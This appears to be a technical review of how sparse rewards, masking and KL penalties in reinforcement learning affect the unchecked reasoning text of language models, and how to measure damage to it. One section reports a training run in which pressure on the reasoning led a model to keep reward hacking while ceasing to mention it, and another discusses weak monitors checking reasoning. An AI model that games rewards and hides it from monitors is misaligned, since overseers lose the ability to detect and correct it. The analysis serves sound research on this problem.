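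The labelling pipeline caught 80.6% of the errors that the researchers had planted in Wikipedia passages, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged entities. The simplest probe only reads the model's activity and cannot change its text. A more accurate version also changes the model by adding small sets of weights, so Obeso, Arditi and colleagues tried two penalties to keep the model's behaviour close to the original.

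They built only a detector. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used similar probes as a reward to train Gemma-3-12B-IT. One probe locates entities in an answer and another flags those that are probably invented. In a separate context, the model then decides whether to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and writes a short response. Other probes use the activity of a frozen copy of the original model to estimate whether a retraction or correction resolves the problem. Reinforcement learning trains on these short responses, so the original answer is not scored or directly trained on.

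The original answers changed anyway. The complete system reduced invented claims by 58%, and 10 of those 58 points came from the model inventing less in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which influenced the text that followed, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The 10-point reduction is a beneficial case of drift, because training on one kind of text improved another. Prasad and colleagues also report that performance on standard benchmarks held steady, but those benchmarks may not measure whether explanations became less clear.

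### Which added terms read the text

Many of these rewards include extra terms to protect usefulness. Some terms only involve counting. Others require a model to read the text, so no part of it is strictly unchecked any more, although one score may cover hundreds of tokens.

| Added term | Source | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Counts supported claims |
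| Relevance | Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Reads the whole answer and compares it with the original model's |
| Format penalty | Wang, Yang and colleagues | Reads the response for garbled or repeated text |
| Information density | Wang, Yang and colleagues | Reads the response for useful detail |
| Coverage of listed facts | Li, Wang and colleagues | Counts listed facts |
| General reward | Li, Wang and colleagues | Reads the answer and predicts human preference |
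| Length penalty | Li, Wang and colleagues | Counts tokens beyond 850 |
| Legibility and substantiveness | Prasad and colleagues | Reads the retraction or correction, not the original answer |

How the reward combines its terms also matters. Under the all-or-nothing reward, a garbled answer can still get 0.8 if all its claims are correct. Prasad and colleagues multiply their scores, so a correction that scores zero for legibility gets no reward, however accurate it is. They added legibility and substantiveness because a probe trained to recognise good corrections won't necessarily measure either quality.

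A judge that reads the text doesn't necessarily provide a useful training signal. Wang, Yang and colleagues replaced their density penalty with a judge that compared each answer's information density with the original model's and was meant to ignore accuracy. The number of claims hardly rose. They suspect that the judge kept preferring the shorter, more accurate answers because the original ones contained so many errors. Using a simple ratio of new claims to original claims made answers longer, but produced the lowest accuracy of the three methods on every long-answer test.

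## Constraints that hold the unchecked text in place

Adding a judge to the reward means running another model, which may reward the wrong things. A KL penalty can limit drift without judging the text, by keeping the trained model close to a reference model. Choosing the trained tokens at random is meant only to stop the mask itself from causing drift.

### What a KL penalty promises

With a KL penalty, the trainer looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

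$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

for each prompt $x$. The divergence compares probabilities of whole responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model could give any response any probability, the best policy would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives $R = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

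$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Now split each response into a checked part $c$ and an unchecked part $u$, and suppose the reward depends only on $c$. All responses with the same checked part then have their reference probabilities multiplied by the same factor. Among those responses the factor cancels, so

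$$\pi^*(u \mid c, x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(u \mid c, x)$$

If $c$ is the final answer, then for each answer, the ideal policy has the same distribution of reasoning as the reference model. This holds even though the reasoning comes before the answer, because the equation groups complete responses by their answers.

The unchecked text can still change overall because the proportion of right answers changes. Suppose the reference model's reasoning is garbled in 10% of responses with right answers and 5% of those with wrong ones. If 20% of its answers are right, 6% of all its responses have garbled reasoning. Raising the share of right answers to 90% increases that to 9.5%, even though the model is no more likely to garble its reasoning for either kind of answer. Average length can change in the same way. If responses with right answers average 3,000 tokens and those with wrong ones 2,000, the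 overall average rises from 2,200 to 2,900.

With a reward of 1 for a right answer, a $\beta$ of about 0.28 produces this shift. A smaller $\beta$ would bring the share of right answers closer to 100%, but garbling could never exceed 10%. So in the ideal case, a weak penalty protects the unchecked text as well as a strong one. Either way, the model also keeps the reference model's faults, so the penalty is most useful when the reference already writes well.

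### Why real training falls short

Actual training takes a limited number of noisy steps, so the strength of the penalty matters a great deal. In the example, a model that garbled all its right answers would add log(1/0.1), or 2.3, to the divergence for each one. The resulting penalty is 0.64 with $\beta$ at 0.28, more than half the reward for a right answer, but only 0.0023 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001. In the ideal case, garbling doesn't increase the reward, so even a tiny penalty would eventually prevent it, but in a real run the noise in the updates or a bias in the token weights could easily outweigh such a small penalty.

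The penalty also has no effect at first, because the gradient of the divergence is zero while the model still equals the reference. The model has to drift somewhat before the penalty starts to counteract the drift. The ideal policy assumes that the trainer can adjust each response separately, but an update to one response also changes others through shared weights.

GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. When one response in 16 is right, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the rewards count about four times as much relative to the penalty as they would without the division. A given $\beta$ is therefore weakest on questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. Some trainers also update the reference model during the run, as DeepSeek did, and the penalty then no longer counts drift from before the update.

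Masking the penalty along with the reward removes most of the protection. The divergence over whole responses is a sum over positions,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}_t\Big]$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ compares the two models' next-token probabilities at position $t$. Suppose the models differ by 0.01 at every position of a 4,000-token response. The full sum is 40, but a two-token mask leaves only 0.02 of it, and the other 3,998 positions can drift at no cost. The derivation above no longer applies, because it needs every term. A trainer can keep the full penalty by masking only the reward term, but the backward pass then has to cover every position again, which gives up the memory that the mask was meant to save.

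### Penalties on the confident tokens

A full penalty resists useful changes as well as harmful ones, and DAPO and several other recent methods leave it out. In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a uniform penalty slowed learning and that removing it entirely led to collapse. Their method, Archer, applies the penalty only to tokens where the model is confident. The figures here come from a 2026 revision of the July 2025 paper.

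Archer keeps every token in the update but ranks the tokens within each response by entropy and constrains the less uncertain ones more tightly. The most uncertain fifth have no KL penalty, and their probabilities can change by up to 50% before PPO's limit applies. The other four fifths have a KL penalty of 0.001 and a limit of 20%. This is meant to keep facts, spelling and routine steps close to the original model while the model explores different lines of reasoning.

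To test the penalty, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5B-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on programming problems and varied the weight on the confident tokens. They measured accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5, a programming benchmark, and averaged it over eight attempts.

| KL weight on confident tokens | Accuracy (%) | Effect during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.6 | Entropy fell quickly and repetition rose |
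| 0.001 | 29.4 | The setting they adopted |
| 0.005 | 26.2 | The model stayed closer to the original but learned more slowly |

The reward depends on whether the finished program works, so at least the reasoning is sparsely checked. The result is also unusually direct evidence that a KL penalty can limit a visible kind of drift. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured repetition by counting repeated word sequences, so the result does not extend to coherence or legibility.

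PPO's limit had a similar effect. In runs with a limit of 40% on the uncertain tokens, loosening the limit on the confident ones from 20% to 30% made repetition rise faster and lowered accuracy from 28.7% to 26.0%. Tightening it to 10% slowed learning and lowered accuracy to 24.6%. The model was much less sensitive to the limit on uncertain tokens. The confident tokens therefore seem to need tighter control for stability, even though most of the useful learning happens on the uncertain ones.

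They also tried masking the confident tokens while keeping Archer's other settings. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 67.1% with Archer and 66.0% with the mask, a small difference given how much Zhao and colleagues' repeated runs varied. Archer has no KL penalty on uncertain tokens, so masking the confident ones removed the only KL penalty in the objective as well as their share of the reward. Keeping the penalty on those tokens while masking their rewards would show which of the two matters.

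Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, used a similar penalty in a method called SENT. It too leaves the uncertain fifth of tokens free, but it applies a coefficient of 0.5 to the rest, and of 2 to a tiny group that probably does the most to reduce entropy. SENT finds this group by computing, for each confident token,

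$$\big(\log \pi_t - \overline{\log \pi}\big)\,\big(A_t - \overline{A}\big)$$

where the bars mark averages over the batch. The product is large when a token is more probable than average and also has a higher advantage than average. Reinforcing such a token makes the model even more certain of it.

SENT also sorts the training problems. Before training, the model answers each problem eight times, and problems on which its answers agree come first. Cao and colleagues tested the parts separately on the same 1.5B model that Liu, Wang and colleagues used. These are averages of their results on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem:

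| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.9 |
| GRPO | 35.4 |
| GRPO, confident tokens masked | 42.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty on confident tokens | 42.3 |
| The same, with the stronger penalty on some | 43.3 |
| GRPO, problems sorted | 42.1 |
| SENT (both penalties, problems sorted) | 43.8 |

Ordinary GRPO made this model worse, so beating it is a weak test. Sorting the problems helped nearly as much as the penalty did. The simple penalty did no better than the mask, while adding the stronger penalty gained 0.7 points over the mask. Together, Archer and SENT suggest that penalising confident tokens works about as well as masking them, and perhaps slightly better, though most of the evidence is about accuracy.

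Neither method is likely to keep response length fixed, because uncertain tokens carry no penalty and the model can still change course at these forks. Consistent with this, Cao and colleagues report that the 1.5B model's responses averaged 4,113 tokens with SENT, compared with 2,530 after ordinary GRPO.

They interpret the extra length as deeper reasoning, but their results with Qwen2.5-Math-7B only partly support this. On MATH-500, responses averaged 1,146 tokens with SENT and 712 with GRPO, yet accuracy was slightly lower with SENT, at 73.8% versus 74.8%. On the two AIME sets, SENT's responses were only slightly longer and much more accurate, so the extra text seems to have been useful on some problems and wasted on others.

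The two methods' coefficients differ by a factor of at least 500, yet Archer's accuracy fell when its coefficient rose only fivefold. The same coefficient evidently has different effects in different training setups. In Chen, Yao and Kong's distillation runs, for example, a coefficient of 0.5 produced only a small part of the gradient. To tell whether a penalty is having an effect, a trainer should therefore compare its gradient with the rest of the update, or measure how far the model has moved from the reference.

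### Choosing the trained tokens at random

A mask that always keeps the same kinds of token always leaves out the rest. The 80/20 mask usually excludes the tokens that end a response, and further training doesn't change that. Random selection gives every token some chance of contributing, and the trainer can correct for how small that chance is.

Sang and colleagues base their method on a correction from survey statistics, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If token $t$ enters the update with probability $p_t$, and $g_t$ is its gradient, the trainer uses $m_t g_t / p_t$ in place of $g_t$. The mask $m_t$ is 1 with probability $p_t$ and 0 otherwise, so its average is $p_t$, and

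$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{m_t}{p_t}\,g_t\right] = \frac{p_t}{p_t}\,g_t = g_t$$

The same is true of the sum over all tokens, even if the choices of different tokens depend on each other. The only condition is that every $p_t$ is above zero.

In the simplest version, every token has the same probability of being kept, which is 0.5 in the experiments. The other version keeps everything up to a random cut, which is equally likely to fall anywhere after the first 100 tokens. In a 4,000-token response, the token at position 2,000 is kept about half the time and has a weight of 1.95. The last token has a 1 in 3,901 chance of being kept and a weight of 3,901. Training on the stop token, which comes last, is therefore correct on average but extremely uneven, and most batches contain little direct training on how to end a long response.

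Sang and colleagues compared both versions with GRPO on all tokens and with a rule that always kept the first half of each response. They ran each method five times. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-8B with 95% confidence intervals.

| Trained tokens | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.8 ± 0.3 | 25.7 ± 1.7 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
| Random half | 76.8 ± 0.6 | 24.5 ± 0.9 | 20.7 ± 1.0 |
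| Up to a random cut | 76.4 ± 1.0 | 23.6 ± 1.4 | 20.1 ± 1.8 |
| First half, always | 63.3 ± 0.4 | 19.0 ± 1.3 | 15.9 ± 1.4 |

All three reduced versions trained on about half the tokens, but only the fixed rule clearly lost accuracy. Given 16 attempts at each problem, the model it produced could still solve most of them at least once, about as many as with full training. But it had become less reliable, as one might expect if training never reached the part of the response where the model checks its work and gives the answer.

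Entropy also ended at about the same level with random selection as with full training, and stayed higher under the fixed rule. This suggests that random selection at 50% coverage adds little drift beyond what full training causes, though similar entropy does not guarantee similar prose.

The results with Qwen2.5-Math-7B were less reassuring. On AIME 2024, accuracy was 25.9% with all tokens, 19.0% with a random half, 17.0% with random cuts and 3.7% with the fixed rule. Sang and colleagues treat the first three as equal because their confidence intervals overlap, but the intervals for the two random methods span 13 and 16 points, so the five runs don't rule out a real loss.

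The correction also makes the update noisier. For a single token with selection probability $p$, the average squared size of the corrected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big\|\frac{m}{p}\,g\Big\|^2\right] = \frac{1}{p}\,\|g\|^2$$

At 50% coverage it doubles. At 0.1% coverage, closer to the extremely sparse distillation experiments, it grows 1,000 times.

For a whole response, the growth in the update's average squared size depends on how closely its tokens' gradients point in the same direction. Suppose a response has 4,000 tokens with gradients of equal size, and each token has a 0.1% chance of selection. On average, the trainer picks four tokens and multiplies each one's gradient by 1,000. If all 4,000 gradients point the same way, any four represent the rest well, and the average squared size grows by only 25%. If the gradients are all at right angles, it grows by the full factor of 1,000.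 In either case, about one response in 55 would contribute nothing because none of its tokens would be selected.

Larger batches average out some of this noise. Large gradients also cause a second problem, because trainers usually cap the size of each update. The cap shrinks the biggest updates most, so the average is no longer exactly right. Sang and colleagues found that training became unstable once coverage was low enough for the cap to dominate. They prove the equality for any coverage, but their main experiments stayed near 50%, so it has little experimental support at 0.1%.

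When Liu, Xu and colleagues trained on one random token per response in distillation, the runs were stable but learned slowly. Each token in a response of $|y|$ tokens had a $1/|y|$ chance of being selected, and the selected token's loss was then divided by $|y|$ again. Relative to full training, an 8,000-token response counted an eighth as much as a 1,000-token one. Multiplying the selected token's loss by $|y|$ would have corrected this imbalance, but long responses would have added more noise.

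A compromise is to favour some tokens without excluding the rest. A trainer could always include the most uncertain fifth of tokens and include each of the others with probability 0.1 and a weight of 10. This would train on 28% of the tokens, and the average gradient would still match full training. Sang and colleagues suggest choosing probabilities by how informative the tokens are, but they tested only methods that ignore the content. The same weighting would let a trainer estimate a full KL penalty from a random sample of positions, which would save some of the memory the penalty needs.

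Random selection does not check the text, and it cannot remove drift that full training would also cause. For example, if GRPO's division by length favours long wrong answers, a corrected random mask reproduces that bias on average.

### Rewards for fluency

A more direct remedy is to reward the unchecked text for being fluent. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation* (Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran, 2022) does this for style transfer, the task of rewriting a sentence in another tone while keeping its meaning. In one example, "steve was professional" becomes "steve was rude".

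A classifier picked out the words that carried the style, and only those words received the style reward. The remaining words received a reward for preserving the content of the original sentence. A separate language model then scored every word for fluency, and the reward for each token was

$$r_t = 2.0\,r^{\text{style}}_t + 1.0\,r^{\text{content}}_t + 0.5\,P_{\text{LM}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The last term is the probability the language model gave the token. Each token was trained only on its own reward, so a style word's reward could not be credited to the words around it.

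Human raters scored the results from 1 to 5. With one starting model, fluency rose from 3.67 to 4.46 on restaurant and business reviews and from 3.24 to 4.31 on informal and formal writing. A version that spread whole-sentence rewards over the tokens scored 3.68 and 3.37. This suggests that precise rewards can improve fluency along with style. However, Upadhyay and colleagues did not train a version without the fluency term, so how much that term contributed is unknown.

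The term did not always protect fluency. One of their starting models had learned to copy its input, so its sentences were mostly as fluent as the human originals. As training taught the model to change the style, its fluency fell from 4.67 to 3.52 on the reviews and from 3.83 to 3.09 on the other set. The setting is far from that of modern reasoning models. Sentences averaged 8 words in one set and 13 in the other, and every word had at least one reward, so none of the text was unchecked.

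A reward for likelihood favours the most predictable word at every point, a weakness that a KL penalty avoids. Suppose the language model gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "but" a probability of 0.4. A model that copies these proportions gets an average fluency reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, while one that always writes "so" gets 0.6. Over a long response, the reward would also favour loops, since a phrase that has already appeared many times is very easy to predict.

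Using the logarithm of the probability does not solve this by itself. But the KL penalty contains the missing part, as one can see by writing it out for a single position:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\big] + H(\pi)$$

The first term rewards tokens that are likely under the reference model, and the second rewards entropy. Their sum is highest when the model's token probabilities match the reference model's, so neither predictable loops nor random words maximize it.

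The KL penalty does not distinguish good writing from bad when the reference model would rarely produce either. To tell them apart, a trainer needs a judge that reads the text, or a reward for some measurable property of it, such as DeepSeek's language-consistency reward.

### What happens when the training signal reads the reasoning

Judging a model's reasoning can change what the model reveals in it. If training penalizes a model for describing a reward hack, the model can avoid the penalty by hacking without mentioning it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates this effect from a small training run whose training signal acted on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

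During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had increased and become harder to see.

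In a comparable run where the training signal no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. Direct pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the silence about hacks. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

If the reward depends only on the solution, the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's distribution of reasoning for each solution, including how often the reasoning mentions a hack. Training could make hacking more common, but a given hack would be no more likely to go unmentioned. This no longer holds if the reward also depends on the reasoning, because two responses with the same solution can then earn different rewards.

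Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not be enough to protect it in practice. In small experiments reported in the research note on optimising the final output, penalising content only in the output also suppressed it in the reasoning. A strong KL penalty on the reasoning tokens might limit this spread, but the ideal-case argument cannot be used to estimate by how much, because it leaves out the shared weights that cause the spread.

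A language model judging legibility may give a passage a lower score because it admits to cheating, even though legibility alone gives no direct reason to punish the admission. A simpler measure, such as a count of words in the target language, avoids this problem. The count stays the same whether the model describes its shortcut or hides it, as long as it writes in that language. A length penalty is less neutral, since a sentence admitting to a shortcut uses tokens without making the answer more likely to pass.

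## How to measure damage in the unchecked text

Suppose two models give the same final answer to every problem, but one writes a clear derivation first and the other writes 3,000 tokens of gibberish. An outcome reward scores them equally because it grades only the final answer. A mathematics benchmark uses new problems but also grades only the answer, so it scores them equally too. In two-token distillation, the training score covers the selected tokens and the benchmark covers the answer, so neither grades the rest. Accuracy falls if the damage reaches text that the answer depends on, but it is a poor measure of whether the other text is still readable. Detecting that requires other measurements, and each misses some kinds of damage.

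### Entropy and divergence at trained and untrained positions

An average over all positions can hide drift in the untrained ones. Suppose a mask selects 800 of a response's 4,000 tokens for training. Divergence from the reference model stays at 0.10 at the trained positions and rises from 0.001 to 0.01 at the others. The overall average rises by only about a third, from 0.021 to 0.028, even though divergence at the untrained positions has grown tenfold.

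One way to measure the damage is to run the original and trained models over the same text, compare their next-token probabilities at every position, and average the trained and untrained positions separately. Positions should be assigned to these groups using the original model's probabilities, so that the groups stay fixed during training. The baseline should be a run trained on every token, because Wang and colleagues found that uncertain positions change more even without a mask.

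Yao and colleagues separated trained from untrained blocks, but they trained on a quarter of the text. In the one- and two-token experiments, Liu and colleagues computed a single divergence for whole responses, using one response to each of 90 problems. Their published formula sums the divergence over a response, which would make long responses look more divergent, but the size of the values suggests they averaged it.

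It is also safer to measure damage on text from both the original model and the trained model. Text from the original model leaves out passages that only the trained model would write. Text from the trained model includes them, but it can make loops look harmless because the two models barely differ on repeated tokens.

Entropy takes less compute than KL divergence because it needs only one model, but it can miss a complete reversal in probabilities. If the probabilities of "so" and "but" change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, entropy stays at 0.325, while the KL divergence between the two versions is 1.76. A fall in entropy is also ambiguous, since the model may have learned the right step or started to loop.

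A few extreme positions can dominate the average KL divergence. If the trained model gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference model gives it $10^{-9}$, that token alone adds 10 to the divergence at its position. Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed 0.693, which is one reason *Sparse but Critical* uses it, though the cap also limits how high a badly damaged position can score. That study compared only the more probable tokens, which the models would actually sample. This could hide changes to rare tokens, but the results were similar with other cutoffs and with estimates of the full distribution.

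Counting changed parameters is a poor substitute for any of these measures. With a 1.7B student and a 30B teacher, Liu and colleagues found that full training left 80.2% of the parameters essentially unchanged, while the highest-score rule left 89.5% essentially unchanged. Yet the student trained with the highest-score rule ended up four times as far from the teacher.

### Perplexity under a frozen model

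Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $q$ is a frozen model that did not write the text. A perplexity of 8 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among eight equally likely ones. Random words and broken syntax raise perplexity, so it can detect garbling.

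Repetition lowers perplexity. Suppose a response contains 20 copies of a 200-token passage. If the first copy has a perplexity of 8 and each later copy has a perplexity of 1.05, the whole response has a perplexity of about 1.16, which makes it look extremely fluent. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) reports this pattern for repeated phrases and for whole texts repeated up to four times. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) found surprisingly low perplexity in text that had degenerated into loops.

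Damage can raise or lower perplexity. *Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran, Keskar and colleagues, 2020) varied how freely a model sampled its next token. Restrictive settings produced repetitive text with low perplexity, while loose settings produced incoherent text with high perplexity. If a response is half repetition and half gibberish, its average perplexity may look normal, so perplexity is more informative when measured over short windows and combined with a compression test for repetition.

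Good text can also have high perplexity if it uses compact notation or switches language sensibly. If training included a KL penalty, the frozen model should not be the reference model from that penalty, because training has already pushed the text towards high probability under that model.

### Pass@k and diversity

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled responses are correct, the usual estimate is

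$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, can reveal a loss that average accuracy hides. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 20% of the time. After training, it always solves one and never solves the other. Average accuracy rises from 20% to 50%, while pass@16 falls from 97% to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar crossover in real models. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better at small $k$, but their base models overtook them as $k$ grew, on every benchmark and in every model family tested. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent loss of diversity, but it tested only $k$ = 1, 5 and 10, which may be too few attempts to reach the crossover.

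A net change in pass@k can also combine gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training, counting a problem as solvable if any of 256 attempts succeeded. Some unsolvable problems became solvable, but as training continued, other problems becoming unsolvable increasingly offset these gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the problems that the base model solved and the trained model did not. Some apparent losses will be due to chance, since a model with a 1% success rate on a problem will fail all 256 attempts about 8% of the time.

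Pass@k still depends only on final answers, so lucky guesses can inflate it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time.

Other measures compare responses with one another. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 300 training prompts and measured how much they varied in wording, meaning and logical relations. All three kinds of diversity fell during training with an automatically checked reward. The fall may be harmless if the model has settled on one good method, and gibberish can be very diverse, so a reader or judge has to interpret the measure.

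### Tasks outside the training domain

Tests in another domain can detect a general loss of ability. Wang and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained 32B models on programming and found no such loss from the mask, though the accuracy curves were so noisy that they smoothed them over ten points.

A programming test runs the code and ignores the explanation around it, so, like the mathematics score, it can't detect damage to that text. Summaries, essays and explanations for beginners would be better tests if someone grades the whole response, but they could miss damage that appears only in mathematical reasoning.

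### Judge models and human readers

A reader can notice a missing step, a pointless detour or a paragraph that doesn't follow from the one before, but reading is slow. A 4,000-token response is roughly 3,000 English words, or 12 minutes at 250 words a minute, so 300 responses take about 60 hours, and longer if they contain mathematics. A judge model can read far more, but someone has to check its ratings.

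In their study of legibility, Roytburg and colleagues tested a judge on a fairly concrete task, counting the points where a model abandons one approach for another. Two people annotated 60 pieces of reasoning, including 20 that both read. Their rankings of those 20 had a correlation of 0.91, while human and judge rankings had a correlation of 0.72 overall. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.71 on whether any backtracking occurred, but only 0.23 on the exact count. A judge may therefore be good enough to rank models but not to estimate how often a defect occurs. Agreement could be lower for coherence, which has fewer cues as obvious as words like "Wait".

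Raters should see the responses in random order, without knowing which training method produced each one. They should not know whether the answer is correct, because that could influence their opinion of the prose. The set should include some deliberately damaged responses, to estimate how much damage the raters miss. People should also read a random sample of the responses that the judge approved, to find damage it missed.

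### Transfer utility

Roytburg and colleagues measure how legible a piece of reasoning is by whether it helps a weaker model. They split the reasoning into sentences and give the weaker model the problem with the first three sentences, then the first six, and so on. Each time, the weaker model has up to 1,024 tokens to continue and answer. If it gives no readable answer, they prompt it again to force one.

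They record its accuracy in 50 bins, each covering 2% of the reasoning. First-order transfer utility is the average across the bins:

$$\mathrm{FOTU} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu(x)$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the weaker model's accuracy when given the first $x$% of the reasoning, and $X$ is the set of bins with data. With four bins, if the weaker model answers correctly once it is given at least half of the reasoning, the accuracies might be 0, 1, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.75. If it answers correctly only when given all of the reasoning, the score is 0.25.

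Second-order transfer utility looks at when the weaker model first succeeds. If $h(x)$ is the share of first successes in bin $x$, the score is

$$\mathrm{SOTU} = \frac{-\sum_x h(x)\log h(x)}{\log |X|}$$

It is 0 if all first successes fall in the same bin and 1 if they are spread evenly across the bins. This guards against reasoning in which the answer appears immediately or every useful step comes at the end.

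The study covered 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission questions. The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. The transfer scores used only problems that all 12 models had solved. Roytburg and colleagues also ranked the models on three measures of efficiency: length, the share of sentences that nearly repeated an earlier one, and backtracking. In the table, 1 is the best rank and means the least text, repetition or backtracking.

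| Model | Accuracy (%) | Length | Redundancy | Backtracking | First-order transfer | Second-order transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 7 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
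| Magistral-Small | 62 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 9 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The three models with the longest reasoning had the three best first-order scores, while the three with the shortest reasoning ranked 7th, 8th and 12th. A model scores better on efficiency measures when it leaves out steps that a weaker reader needs.

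The relation between transfer and accuracy is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. It reports that the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order transfer. But two of the four most accurate models ranked first and third for transfer, and the correlation between the overall ranks in the table is only about −0.17.

The first-order rankings changed little when other weak models read the text. Excluding any text after the correct answer first appeared gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.84, so stating the answer early does not explain most of the result. Length matters more, since correcting for it gave rankings that had a correlation of 0.73 with the originals.

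To test whether the score predicts how well a weak model can check reasoning, Roytburg and colleagues inserted wrong answers partway through the text and carried the errors to the end. In mathematics, a weak monitor raised fewer false alarms on reasoning from models with higher first-order transfer. The correlation with precision, the share of flagged cases that were wrong, was 0.90 in mathematics and 0.82 on the law-school questions, though on the law-school questions the score did not predict how many errors the monitor caught. On science questions, the relation disappeared after a correction for length, perhaps because the monitors lacked the necessary facts. Existing reward models gave scores almost unrelated to transfer utility, so their scores would probably not reveal a fall in it.

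The test could compare a model before and after sparse training. A higher score afterwards might just reflect longer responses, so the comparison should control for length. The transfer scores exclude wrong answers, so the test should cover those in some other way. We don't know whether the scores match what human readers find clear.

### How many responses to read

Finding no defects in a small sample does not mean that defects are absent. If the true defect rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent responses are all free of defects is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate consistent with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

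$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If raters find no defects in 300 responses, the true defect rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses with no defects found. One defect in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. If raters catch only 80% of defects, finding none in 300 responses gives a limit of about 1.25%.

Comparing two models takes more reading. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the defect rate from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300 responses from each model.

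The calculation applies only to a random sample from the responses of interest. Someone who reads only correct answers will miss many of the overlong ones. After Liu and colleagues fully trained the 1.7B student with the 30B teacher, its responses averaged 16,643 tokens, more than twice the average for correct ones alone. The highest-score rule nearly doubled the length of correct responses but made responses overall only 11% longer. Sampling only finished or unusually fluent responses creates the same problem.

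The prompts also need to be varied. Suppose one prompt in 100 always causes a loop and the others never do. Ten responses to each of 30 random prompts make 300 responses, but there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 prompts causes a loop. One response to each of 300 prompts would reduce that chance to 5%.

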